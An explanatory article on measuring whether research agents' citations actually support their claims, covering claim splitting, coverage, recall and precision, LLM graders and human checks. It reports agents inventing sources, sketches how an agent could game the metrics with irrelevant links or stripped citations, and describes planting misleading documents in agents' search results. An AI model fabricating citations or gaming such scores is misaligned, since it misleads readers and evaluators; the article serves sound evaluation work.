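# Scoring whether AI research agents' claims are supported by their sources, with LLM graders checked by small human panels

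## Research agents, cited claims and what it means for a source to support a claim

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds, reasons over many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one. The citations let readers check the report, but there may be a hundred of them, and few readers will follow them all. To measure how well the sources support a report, researchers split it into claims, have a second language model compare each claim with its source, and ask a few people to check some of the verdicts.

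### From question to cited report

Most research agents now work in much the same way. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a common loop in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads, updates its notes and synthesizes. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop more formally. The agent keeps a research state, which holds its current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. At each step it chooses to plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize. Searching and reading bring in text from outside, while in the other three actions the agent writes the text itself. The output of every action goes into the state, and after the last step the agent writes its report from the state.

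So the agent may be writing from its own notes, several steps after reading the original page. In many systems the notes also pass between models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes MS-Agent and Nvidia's AI-Q, the two open-source systems that led a widely used leaderboard in May 2026. In both, a "searcher" condenses the retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a "researcher" turns these into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, since each handover can garble a fact or separate it from its citation.

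A run's trajectory is the full record of its plans, searches, retrieved pages, intermediate notes and final report. An evaluator can use it to find the step where an error first occurred, but companies do not always provide it in usable form. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, had to rebuild the trajectories of commercial agents from the agents' web interfaces, which showed only what the companies chose to display.

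### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a report on shift work contains this sentence, followed by a link: "A 2019 trial in Bergen found that a 20-minute nap cut medication errors by night nurses by 30%." (The trial is made up for this example.) Four things could be wrong.

1. **The source does not exist.** The link points to a journal article that nobody ever published.
2. **The source is off topic.** The article is real, but it deals with nurses' pay.
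3. **The source is on topic but does not contain the claim.** The article does describe the Bergen trial. In it, the nurses felt 30% less sleepy after a nap and made as many errors as before.
4. **The source contains the claim, and the claim is wrong.** The article gives the 30% figure, but the researchers had miscounted the errors.

Strictly, only the Bergen article about sleepiness is a failure of support. An article on pay does not support the sentence either, but its title is enough to show that. To see that the sleepiness article does not support the sentence, someone has to read it and compare the two detail by detail.

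A source can be on the right topic and still contradict the claim that cites it, sometimes over a single word. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, linked to a page that defines it as an infinite sum. Graders also disagree about such cases. When six language models judged the same citations separately for relevance and for factual support, 263 of their 378 split decisions concerned relevance, most often because a source was on the right topic but its facts did not match the claim.

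### Why checking that a source exists is not enough

Nonexistent sources are the easiest of these faults to count. The largest count comes from scientific papers, whose authors increasingly write with the help of language models. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. They looked up each title in two large scholarly databases, used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were not academic references, and searched Google Scholar for what remained. Some genuine references always fail such a search because of garbled formatting or an obscure venue, so they counted only failures above the rate from before language models came into wide use.

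By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend held to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 nonexistent citations in the four collections for 2025. This is a statistical estimate, not a count of individually identified references. Subtracting the baseline removes matching errors that stay constant from year to year, but not errors that grow.

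Matching errors can greatly distort counts of fabricated references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced, then found on re-examination that the checking software accounted for most of that figure. The corrected count was 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Zhao and colleagues consider their own estimate conservative because their matching tolerates misspelled titles, and a separate audit also found an increase. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter to *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

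Research agents also invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though the archive misses some real pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, which averaged 113 links per question, had the highest rate, at 13.3%. Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers, and the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three.

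A tool of this kind compares a link with a web server, or a title with a catalogue. It never compares the claim with the text of the source, so the Bergen article about sleepiness would pass. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the two things side by side. They had 14 models write cited reports and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it backed the facts in the sentence. These three are some of their results from May 2026, on models that newer ones have since overtaken:

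| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page backs the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

The gap widened when agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that backed the facts dropped from 79% to 17%, while working links and relevance stayed above 95%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share dropped from 80% to 58%. The exact levels depend on the grader, a language model that failed any claim it was uncertain about, but the contrast with the link scores is too large to be easily explained by the grader's strictness. Zhao and colleagues call the misuse of real sources both more common and harder to detect than the invented titles they counted.

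### The "according to" test

A grader needs a definition of support that goes beyond whether the source exists and is on topic. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the modern one, called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the statement "According to *P*, *s*."

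The full definition has four conditions. The system must supply the source along with the sentence. The sentence must be interpretable in its context. Its meaning, spelled out, must be a declarative statement that a listener who knows the date can understand without any other context. This statement must pass the "according to" test.

Spelling out the claim matters because a sentence's meaning can depend on the sentences around it. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence by itself, so the statement to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source in the example gives his birth date, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The claim still passes because any reader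 can do the subtraction. Other inferences are less clear-cut. A page with the running times of three films supports a claim about the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to be strict and not to count an output as fully attributable if it was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a slight detail. The Bergen sentence fails that standard. Nobody could honestly say "according to this article, naps cut medication errors by 30%" when the article found no change in errors.

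Two papers applied the test to cited web answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people apply it to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. The annotators also marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support, with partial covering pages that support only part of a sentence. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) found human evaluation expensive and hard to reproduce, so they used a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, an approach from which present-day graders developed.

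### Faithful and false

The test does not check whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues chose not to judge factuality and left the quality of sources to other measures. A claim can therefore be faithful, meaning its source supports it, but still be false. If the Bergen researchers miscounted, the sentence about medication errors passes the "according to" test and still misinforms the reader. A true sentence can also fail the test if its link leads to a page that does not contain the claim.

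Zhu and colleagues wrote credible-looking documents that argued for false conclusions and planted them in research agents' search results. They used a document only if five language models with web search all judged it misleading. They then ran six combinations of open-source agent and model, along with Google's Gemini Deep Research, and had the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro decide whether each report endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No report did so without a planted document, but 54.7% did on average when there was one. So models that could spot the falsehood when asked to check a document often missed it or passed it on during a long piece of research. A report that cited the planted document accurately would still get full marks for faithfulness to its source.

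Some evaluators score more than faithfulness for this reason. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, grades the existence, faithfulness and applicability of each citation separately. A lawyer can accurately quote a real statute that does not govern the case. Of the three, faithfulness is the one a grader can check using only the claim and the source.

### The scoring procedure

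In outline, scoring a report takes five steps.

1. **Split.** Software or a language model breaks the report into claims, each a single checkable statement, and pairs every claim with the sources cited for it. The share of claims that carry any citation at all comes from this step.
2. **Fetch.** A program retrieves each source and sets aside those it cannot open.
3. **Grade.** A language model, the grader, compares each claim with its source and gives a verdict. It follows a rubric, a set of written criteria that define each possible verdict, such as "supported", "partly supported" and "not supported".
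4. **Check.** A few people, the human panel, judge a sample of the same pairs themselves.
5. **Correct and report.** The sample shows how often the grader errs. The evaluators adjust the overall score accordingly and publish it with its margin of error.

People could in principle do all the grading, and sometimes do for short answers, but trajectories take much longer. Two annotators who checked 20 trajectories for Zhan and colleagues had about 8,800 units to judge, or about 440 per trajectory. Rashkin and colleagues' practiced annotators took an average of 73 seconds to judge a short conversational answer and 264 seconds to judge a news summary. At those speeds, one person would need between 9 and 32 hours to judge a single trajectory, and Rashkin and colleagues wanted five people to judge every item.

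To test a grader, evaluators compare its verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts they treat as correct. Gold labels usually come from people. Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators label each sentence and called in a third when they disagreed. A gold label's reliability depends on who or what assigned it, and in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* the six language models assigned the labels for relevance and support.

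A grader can make two kinds of error. A false pass marks an unsupported claim as supported, and a false fail marks a supported claim as unsupported. These errors can cancel out in the overall support rate. For example, if 800 of 1,000 claims are supported, a grader that wrongly fails 5% of the supported claims and wrongly passes 20% of the unsupported ones will make 40 errors of each kind. It will report a support rate of 80%, which is correct, even though 80 of its verdicts are wrong.

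The two errors also have different consequences. A false fail sends someone to look at a claim that was fine, or unfairly lowers an agent's score. A false pass leaves a bad claim in the report, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of agents that fail to use evidence they have found, checks for the two errors differently. Software first handles mechanical checks, such as whether a quotation appears word for word on the page, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash grades the remaining cases. A person then reads every citation judged unfaithful before it counts, which guards against false fails. To guard against false passes, a person re-grades only a random 10% of the model's passes, without seeing its verdict, until 300 have been confirmed.

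## Splitting a report into claims and measuring citation coverage

To turn a report into claim–citation pairs, evaluators must decide where each claim begins and ends, which claims need a source, and which claims each citation covers. These choices can change the report's score by many percentage points, even with the same grader.

### Sentences and atomic claims

The simplest way to split a report is by sentence, as Liu et al. (2023), Gao et al. (2023) and Onweller et al. (2026) did. This takes little computing, and the same software gives the same result every time. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of citations in clinical answers, describes typical steps. A program strips the formatting so that headings and list numbers do not count as sentences. It removes the citation markers and records their positions, then splits the text and drops anything shorter than 15 characters.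 The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then picks out the sentences that state a clinical claim.

But one sentence can hold several claims. The made-up sentence about the Bergen nurses gives a year, a place, the length of a nap and a 30% fall in errors. If the source confirms everything except the year, the whole sentence fails. Many newer evaluations therefore use atomic claims, which each state a single fact. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report-writing tasks, used a language model to break every sentence into atomic claims.

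Splitting sentences too finely can lose part of their meaning. Zhan and colleagues, who split the agent's plans and notes as well as its report, told their model to separate only truly parallel facts, and only when doing so preserved the meaning. For example, "Errors fell because the nurses napped" should stay whole. If it were split into "errors fell" and "the nurses napped", a source could support both parts, but the causal claim would go unchecked.

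Models also differ in how many claims they find. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, compared several models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses claims or extracts wrong ones. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.707, mainly because it missed more claims. *Peerify* still used Qwen3-4B instead of the GPT model because extraction involves so much text that cost matters. Missed claims are left out of the report's score, so if a model tends to miss unsupported claims, the report will look better than it is.

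A model that misses little of a report's content may still divide the text differently from a person. In a study by Han and colleagues, human annotators extracted 728 claims from two reports, or 7.22 per paragraph. GPT-5-mini extracted only 5.19 per paragraph when it processed 20 sentences at a time. Yet its claims covered 91% of the human ones, as graded by GPT-5, so it probably merged many claims that the annotators kept separate.

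### Restoring the context of a claim

To make a claim explicit enough for the "according to" test, the model that extracts it usually has to replace words such as "it" and "the second trial" with what they refer to. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which extracts claims from documents to summarize them, has its model resolve pronouns and restore missing subjects, times and places. The paper also warns that the model may insert the wrong detail, or so much detail that the claim becomes harder to verify.

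Suppose a report describes a trial in Bergen and then one in Oslo, followed by the sentence "In the second trial, errors fell by 30%." If the model rewrites this as a claim about the Bergen trial, the grader will check it against a source about Oslo and fail it, although the report was right. If the model writes "in the 2019 Oslo trial of 20-minute naps among night nurses, errors fell by 30%", the cited page has to support the year, city and nap length as well as the result.

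As one safeguard, *Attributable by Construction* has the model quote the exact words it based each claim on. Software then searches the document for the quotation and discards the claim if it finds no close match. This shows where a claim came from, but the rewritten claim may still differ in meaning from the quotation.

### Which claims need a source

Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They exempted little more than a system's statements about itself and its questions to the user.

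Han and colleagues exempt more. They sort claims into six types:

- **A:** The claim has a citation in its own sentence.
- **B:** Its citation is elsewhere in the same section or paragraph.
- **C:** Its citation is in an earlier section or paragraph.
- **D:** The claim only introduces or recaps other parts of the report.
- **E:** It needs no citation, for example because it is common knowledge or the writer's own opinion.
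- **F:** It needs a source, but the report gives none.

They then check types A, B and C against the cited pages. Hirsch and colleagues use much the same types but apply them to whole sentences.

The choice of rule can greatly change measured citation coverage. "Night work disrupts sleep" needs a source under Liu and colleagues' rule, but Han and colleagues might treat it as common knowledge. If a report contains ten cited findings and ten uncited sentences like this one, its coverage could be 50% under Liu and colleagues' rule and 100% under Han and colleagues'. Language models are also only moderately good at this sorting. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini assigned the six types with F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.69 against human labels.

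### Which claims a citation covers

Writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences that draw on the same page. If evaluators apply the citation only to the last sentence, the earlier ones appear to have no source. Onweller and colleagues therefore use backward attribution, where a citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it in that passage.

This rule can overstate how many claims have a source. A writer may have meant the citation only for the last sentence, and Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that a reader often cannot tell. The grader may then fail the earlier claims because the cited page does not mention them.

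*Verifiable by Construction* limits the rule with an "attribution window", the number of claim sentences that one citation can cover. A citation also never covers claims that come before the previous citation. In a paragraph of five claims with citations after the second and the fifth, a window of one sentence covers only those two claims, or 40%. A window of two also covers the first and fourth claims, which raises coverage to 80%, and a window of three covers 100%.

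Splitting a sentence with several citations into atomic claims can also make good citations look bad. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) examined 600 sentences written by language models. About 15% had more than one citation, and in four-fifths of those, the citations were grouped at the end of the sentence. Human annotators applied every citation in a group to every fact in the sentence. This reading is reasonable, but if a sentence states two facts and cites two pages, each supporting a different fact, it produces four claim–citation pairs, and the cited page supports the claim in only two of them.

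### Tracing a claim back to earlier evidence

Backward attribution cannot help when the citation comes before the claim. Reports often cite a finding once and then go on discussing it without repeating the citation. Han and colleagues deal with this by having a language model identify the earlier sentences on which a claim depends. The claim then inherits their citations. In symbols, the sources to check for a sentence *s* are

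V(*s*) = C(*s*) ∪ C(*r*₁) ∪ C(*r*₂) ∪ …

where C(*s*) is the set of sources cited in the sentence itself and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the earlier sentences on which it depends.

In one of their examples, a report states, with a citation, that multi-junction solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the improvement to layers of different semiconductor materials and cites nothing. It depends on the first sentence, so it inherits the citation, and the grader checks whether the cited page mentions the layers. A later sentence says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing earlier in the report gives evidence for this, so the claim has no source. Under backward attribution, neither uncited sentence would get a source from the citation before it.

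Han and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that collects every citation within a fixed number of sentences around the claim. They used 131 claims for which people had recorded the right evidence. On average, 71% of the citations their method found were correct, and it found 74% of the correct ones. The simpler method scored 68% and 80% with a window of five sentences, and 56% and 93% with a window of 15. So tracing the meaning brought in fewer irrelevant sources, but its advantage over the five-sentence window was small. The test included only claims that the model had already recognized as type B or C, so results on a whole report would probably be worse.

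### Coverage, recall and precision

Once the pairs are settled, three fractions describe how well a report is cited:

- **Citation coverage** = claims with at least one citation ÷ claims that need a source
- **Citation recall** = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need a source
- **Citation precision** = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose that 10 claims in a report need a source. Eight of them have citations, so coverage is 80%. Six of the 10 are fully supported by their citations, so recall is 60%. The report has 12 citations, and eight of them support the claim they are attached to, so precision is 67%.

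Suppose that one of the two cited but unsupported claims is a sentence with a single citation, and that the cited page supports half of it. If an evaluator splits this sentence into two atomic claims, the report has 11 claims, seven of them fully supported. Recall rises from 60% to 64%, although the text is unchanged. If the page had supported neither half, the same split would have lowered recall to 6 out of 11, or 55%. Scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluator split all the reports in the same way.

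An agent can also change the figures by citing differently. The table shows how the split and two changes to the citations affect them.

| | Coverage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 8/10 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Half-supported sentence split in two | 9/11 = 82% | 7/11 = 64% | 9/13 = 69% |
| Irrelevant links added to the two uncited claims | 10/10 = 100% | 6/10 = 60% | 8/14 = 57% |
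| All citations removed except three that each fully support a different claim | 3/10 = 30% | 3/10 = 30% | 3/3 = 100% |

An agent can get perfect coverage by adding irrelevant links that support nothing. It can also get perfect precision by removing most of its citations, which leaves readers unable to check seven of the ten claims. Neither change raises recall, but recall alone would not penalize an agent for citing twenty useless sources alongside one good one.

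Metrics with similar names can use different formulas. Han and colleagues' "evidence coverage" is the share of all claims, including those that need no source, that are of type A, B or C. If the original report in the example also had five sentences of recap, its evidence coverage would be 8 out of 15, or 53%. Their "claim factuality" is the share of type A, B and C claims that the sources support. It would be 6 out of 8, or 75%, because it excludes the two claims without a source.

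### Partial support and redundant citations

The definitions of recall and precision used here come from Liu and colleagues (2023). They counted a sentence towards recall if its cited pages together fully supported it. Precision was harder to define because a citation can support only part of a sentence. In one of their examples, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites a separate page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both are useful. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a partly supporting citation towards precision if the sentence's citations together supported all of it and none did so alone. The four search engines they tested averaged 74.5% precision and 51.5% recall.

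Gao and colleagues automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. For recall, a grading model checks whether all the cited passages, joined together, support the sentence. For precision, the software looks for irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone but the other citations together do. If all the citations together fail to support the sentence, none counts as precise.

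Both approaches accept redundant citations that each support the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. The approaches differ when redundant citations each support only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence says that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, and it cites two pages that support the first claim and one that supports the second. Liu and colleagues would count all three citations as good, but ALCE would count only the one about cholesterol. It labels each heart page irrelevant because the other page still supports that claim, even though removing both would leave half the sentence unsupported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

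An agent can get high citation recall and precision by copying its sources, so high scores on both do not guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues found that an answer that simply copied the top search result and cited it had almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Liu and colleagues found that the search engines with the most precise citations gave the answers that people found least helpful. They suspected that some engines had copied text that had little to do with the question. The study covered only four engines, so the evidence is weak.

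### Counting supported citations

A research agent may give a hundred citations where a search engine gives five, and the percentage of citations that are supported does not show this difference. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, also reports the number of supported citations. Its grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement with its link. If several statements with the same link describe exactly the same fact, it keeps only one. It then reads each linked page and decides whether the page supports the statement.

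From these verdicts they calculate two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, worked out for each task and then averaged over all tasks. A task with no citations scores zero. The effective citation count is the average number of passing pairs per task. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still used both measures in October 2026. These are some of the original results, for systems that ran in April and May 2025:

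| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |

GPT-4o scored higher than Gemini on accuracy, but Gemini produced more than 20 times as many supported statements. Onweller and colleagues also found that companies whose models cited more tended to have less accurate citations. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly seven times as many effective citations as GPT-4o and was also more accurate.

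The effective citation count rewards length, so an agent can raise it by padding a report with trivial facts that are easy to source. Averaging citation accuracy over tasks can also be misleading. If an agent gets 2 out of 2 citations right on one task and 50 out of 100 on another, its citation accuracy averages 75%, although only 51% of its citations are correct.

The most important gap is that neither number reflects uncited claims. An agent could leave half of its claims without a source and still have an accuracy of 100%. The grader also judges every link separately, so both citations in the cycling sentence would fail unless the grader had first split the sentence in two.

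### Comparing every statement with every source

All the measures so far compare a claim only with the sources cited for it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) compares it with every source the answer lists. The method uses two matrices, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation matrix, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if not. In the factual-support matrix, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model, GPT-5 by default, fills in the second matrix.

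Cells that contain 1 in both matrices are accurate citations. Three measures follow:

- **Citation accuracy** = accurate citations ÷ all citations
- **Citation thoroughness** = accurate citations ÷ all cells in which a source supports a statement
- **Unsupported statements** = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

In a worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 57%. The support matrix contains ten 1s, each marking a statement that a source supports. The four accurate citations cover four of those ten, so thoroughness is 40%. One of the six relevant statements has no support from any listed source.

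Comparing the two matrices distinguishes a misplaced citation from a missing source. If a statement cites the wrong page but another listed page supports it, the agent had the evidence and only needs to correct the citation. If the statement's whole row in the support matrix is empty, the agent listed no evidence for it. This method requires many more verdicts because every statement must be checked against every source. An answer with 50 statements and 40 sources needs 2,000.

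Low thoroughness is not necessarily a fault. If every statement cites one page that fully supports it, and four other listed pages also support it, accuracy and recall are both 100% but thoroughness is only 20%. Readers lose little, since one good source is enough to check a statement.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. These are some of their results for research agents, as of August 27, 2025:

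| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |

YouChat's ARI mode listed about 199 sources per answer, far more than any other system. It scored highest on thoroughness, but most of its citations were wrong and most of its relevant statements were not supported by any listed source. A long list of sources is therefore poor evidence that a report is well supported. On questions taken from public debates, every research agent except ARI gave one-sided answers more than half the time.

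The exact figures are uncertain because some of them are inconsistent. The paper reports that ARI cited all 199 sources it listed, but 39 statements with 1.7 citations each come to only about 66 citations. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table and 40.3% in its text. Errors of this size would be unlikely to remove the wide gap between ARI's thoroughness and its accuracy, but they make small differences between systems unreliable.

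### When supported claims add up to a falsehood

Every measure described so far treats a report as a collection of separate claims. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that a paragraph can be false even if sources support every claim in it. They asked the model Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football coach. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of the coach. Wikipedia supports both facts, but a reader will think they concern the same person.

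The biography scored 100% on FActScore, which splits a text into atomic facts and reports the share that a reference source supports, even though it mixed up different people named Dick Hanley. Citation recall can miss the same error, since each fact can correctly cite a page about a different Dick Hanley. Splitting is partly responsible, because the verdict depends on how much context each claim keeps. For example, "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of one person with that name, but "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" is false.

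To catch such errors, Chiang and Lee group the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then check each group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches it. They tested this method, called D-FActScore, on biographies for 500 names, which were shared by an average of 4.6 people each. Human annotators using it gave two open models of the time scores 8% to 16% lower than with FActScore. Newer models may well confuse namesakes less often, but a measure that checks each fact separately will still miss the error when they do.

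Grouping by person does not catch every misleading combination. Suppose a report states, "The hospital introduced naps in March. Medication errors fell by 30% in April." Both sentences are about the same hospital, and a good source may support each of them. But many readers will conclude that the naps reduced the errors, a claim that may appear in neither source.

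## How a grader applies a rubric to a claim and its source

The grader judges each claim–citation pair in a grading call, a single request that contains the claim, the text of the cited page and the rubric. Even a very capable model can give the wrong verdict if the page text is incomplete or the rubric is vague.

### One grading call

Suppose the sentence about the night nurses in Bergen cites a journal article. A pipeline like that of Onweller and colleagues takes these steps:

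1. **Fetch the page.** A program opens the link and extracts the text. If ten claims cite the article, it fetches the text once and uses it for all ten.
2. **Cut it to length.** Long pages cost more to grade, so the program may keep only the first few thousand characters.
3. **Fill in the prompt.** It inserts the claim, without its citation marker, and the page text into fixed instructions that state the criterion and the possible scores.
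4. **Return a verdict.** The grader gives a score and often a short reason, for instance that the nurses in the article felt less sleepy but made as many errors as before.

The reason helps a person reviewing the verdict find the right passage or notice that the grader received only a login page.

### Three criteria

Onweller and colleagues score each pair of claim and source 0 or 1 on three things: whether the link works, whether the source is relevant, and whether it supports the claim factually. A program checks the link without using a language model. It gives a 1 if the link returns readable content and a 0 if the page is missing, takes too long to load or blocks access. For relevance, a grader reads only the first 5,000 characters of the page, roughly 800 words, and decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim.

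To score support, a grader compares the claim's facts, numbers and dates with the page. It gives a 1 if they are "supported or consistent" and a 0 if the page contradicts them or does not mention them, or if the grader is uncertain. These criteria can conflict. For example, an article that never counted medication errors is consistent with a claim that they fell by 30%, which suggests a 1, but it does not mention the fall, which calls for a 0.

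The May 2026 test used 14 models, which answered queries from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. All 11 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had working links more than 94% of the time and relevant pages more than 80% of the time. But the share of pairs in which the page supported the fact ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Larger models did not always do better. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 69%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54%.

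These percentages cover only the queries for which a model produced a report with valid citations. The open model Pixtral Large scored 51% for support, slightly more than GPT-5.4, but produced such a report for only 17% of queries. The paper reports 130 queries, but success rates such as 16.7% and 83.3% are impossible with that number. All 14 success rates are consistent with 30 queries per model, or a multiple of 30.

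### Does more searching weaken support?

Onweller and colleagues tested seven limits on tool calls, such as searches and page visits. The full results show where factual support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

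They attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has gathered many passages is more likely to mix up which page each fact came from. Links and relevance held up for both models, so the agents were still finding pages on the right topics.

The drop is large, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall comes between 2 and 10 calls, and the paper gives no sample sizes. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could come from as few as 14 pairs, with 11 supported, and Claude's 80.0% from as few as five. Without the two-call results, Claude still falls from 74% to 58% and GPT-5.4 from 46% to 17%, though most of GPT-5.4's remaining drop comes at the last increase in calls.

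The scoring method may also penalize longer reports. An agent that searches more may write longer passages and attach more citations to each sentence. When the grader uses backward attribution and judges each citation separately, longer passages and extra citations both create claim-source pairs that fail, even if the passage as a whole is well sourced.

Cutting pages short could have a similar effect. Onweller and colleagues state the 5,000-character limit only for the relevance grader, but their algorithm passes the same stored text to both graders, so it is unclear whether the support grader saw whole pages. If it did not, scores could fall simply because agents had read further into their sources. Suppose the sources support 90 of 100 claims, and the grader makes no mistakes about the text it sees. If the supporting passage lies beyond the cut for 10% of those 90 claims, the grader passes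 81. If reading further raises that share to 50%, the grader passes only 45, although the agent is just as accurate. Relevance scores would barely change, because the top of a page usually shows what it is about.

Some of the decline may well be real. A flaw in the grader cannot easily explain why GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude only 22, unless the two models cited very different kinds of pages or wrote very different reports. But the size of the decline is uncertain, because Onweller and colleagues do not name the grader model or report how often they agreed with the 50 to 100 verdicts they reviewed to calibrate it.

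Separate verdicts for "contradicted" and "absent" would have made the result easier to interpret. Cutting text from a page can easily remove a fact, but it seldom makes the page contradict an accurate claim about that fact. Because both cases score 0, readers can't tell from the published figures which became more common.

### Cut, blocked and changed pages

A grader can receive the wrong text even when the source hasn't been cut, because many websites block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues requested the links in three models' answers, 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links returned an "access forbidden" code. Most of these links were to academic publishers and research sites such as ScienceDirect and ResearchGate. A check with an automated browser found that 99.7% of such pages were live.

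A single website can distort a model's score. Reddit, which limits automated requests, accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links. Rao and colleagues counted these links as live after checking some by hand. If they had counted them all as dead, GPT-5.1's rate of failed links would have risen from 8.5% to 26.7%. An evaluator who counts blocked pages as failures may therefore rank an agent that cites journals below one that cites open blogs.

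Unnoticed blocks are harder to correct. Some sites return a page that loads normally but contains only a login form. A journal may show an article's abstract but keep the results behind a paywall. The link then works and the topic matches, but the grader cannot find the 30% figure and fails the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' test, only one of GPT-5.4's links failed in 2,159 checks, so refused links cannot explain why pages supported 48% of its claims, though incomplete pages could explain part of the shortfall.

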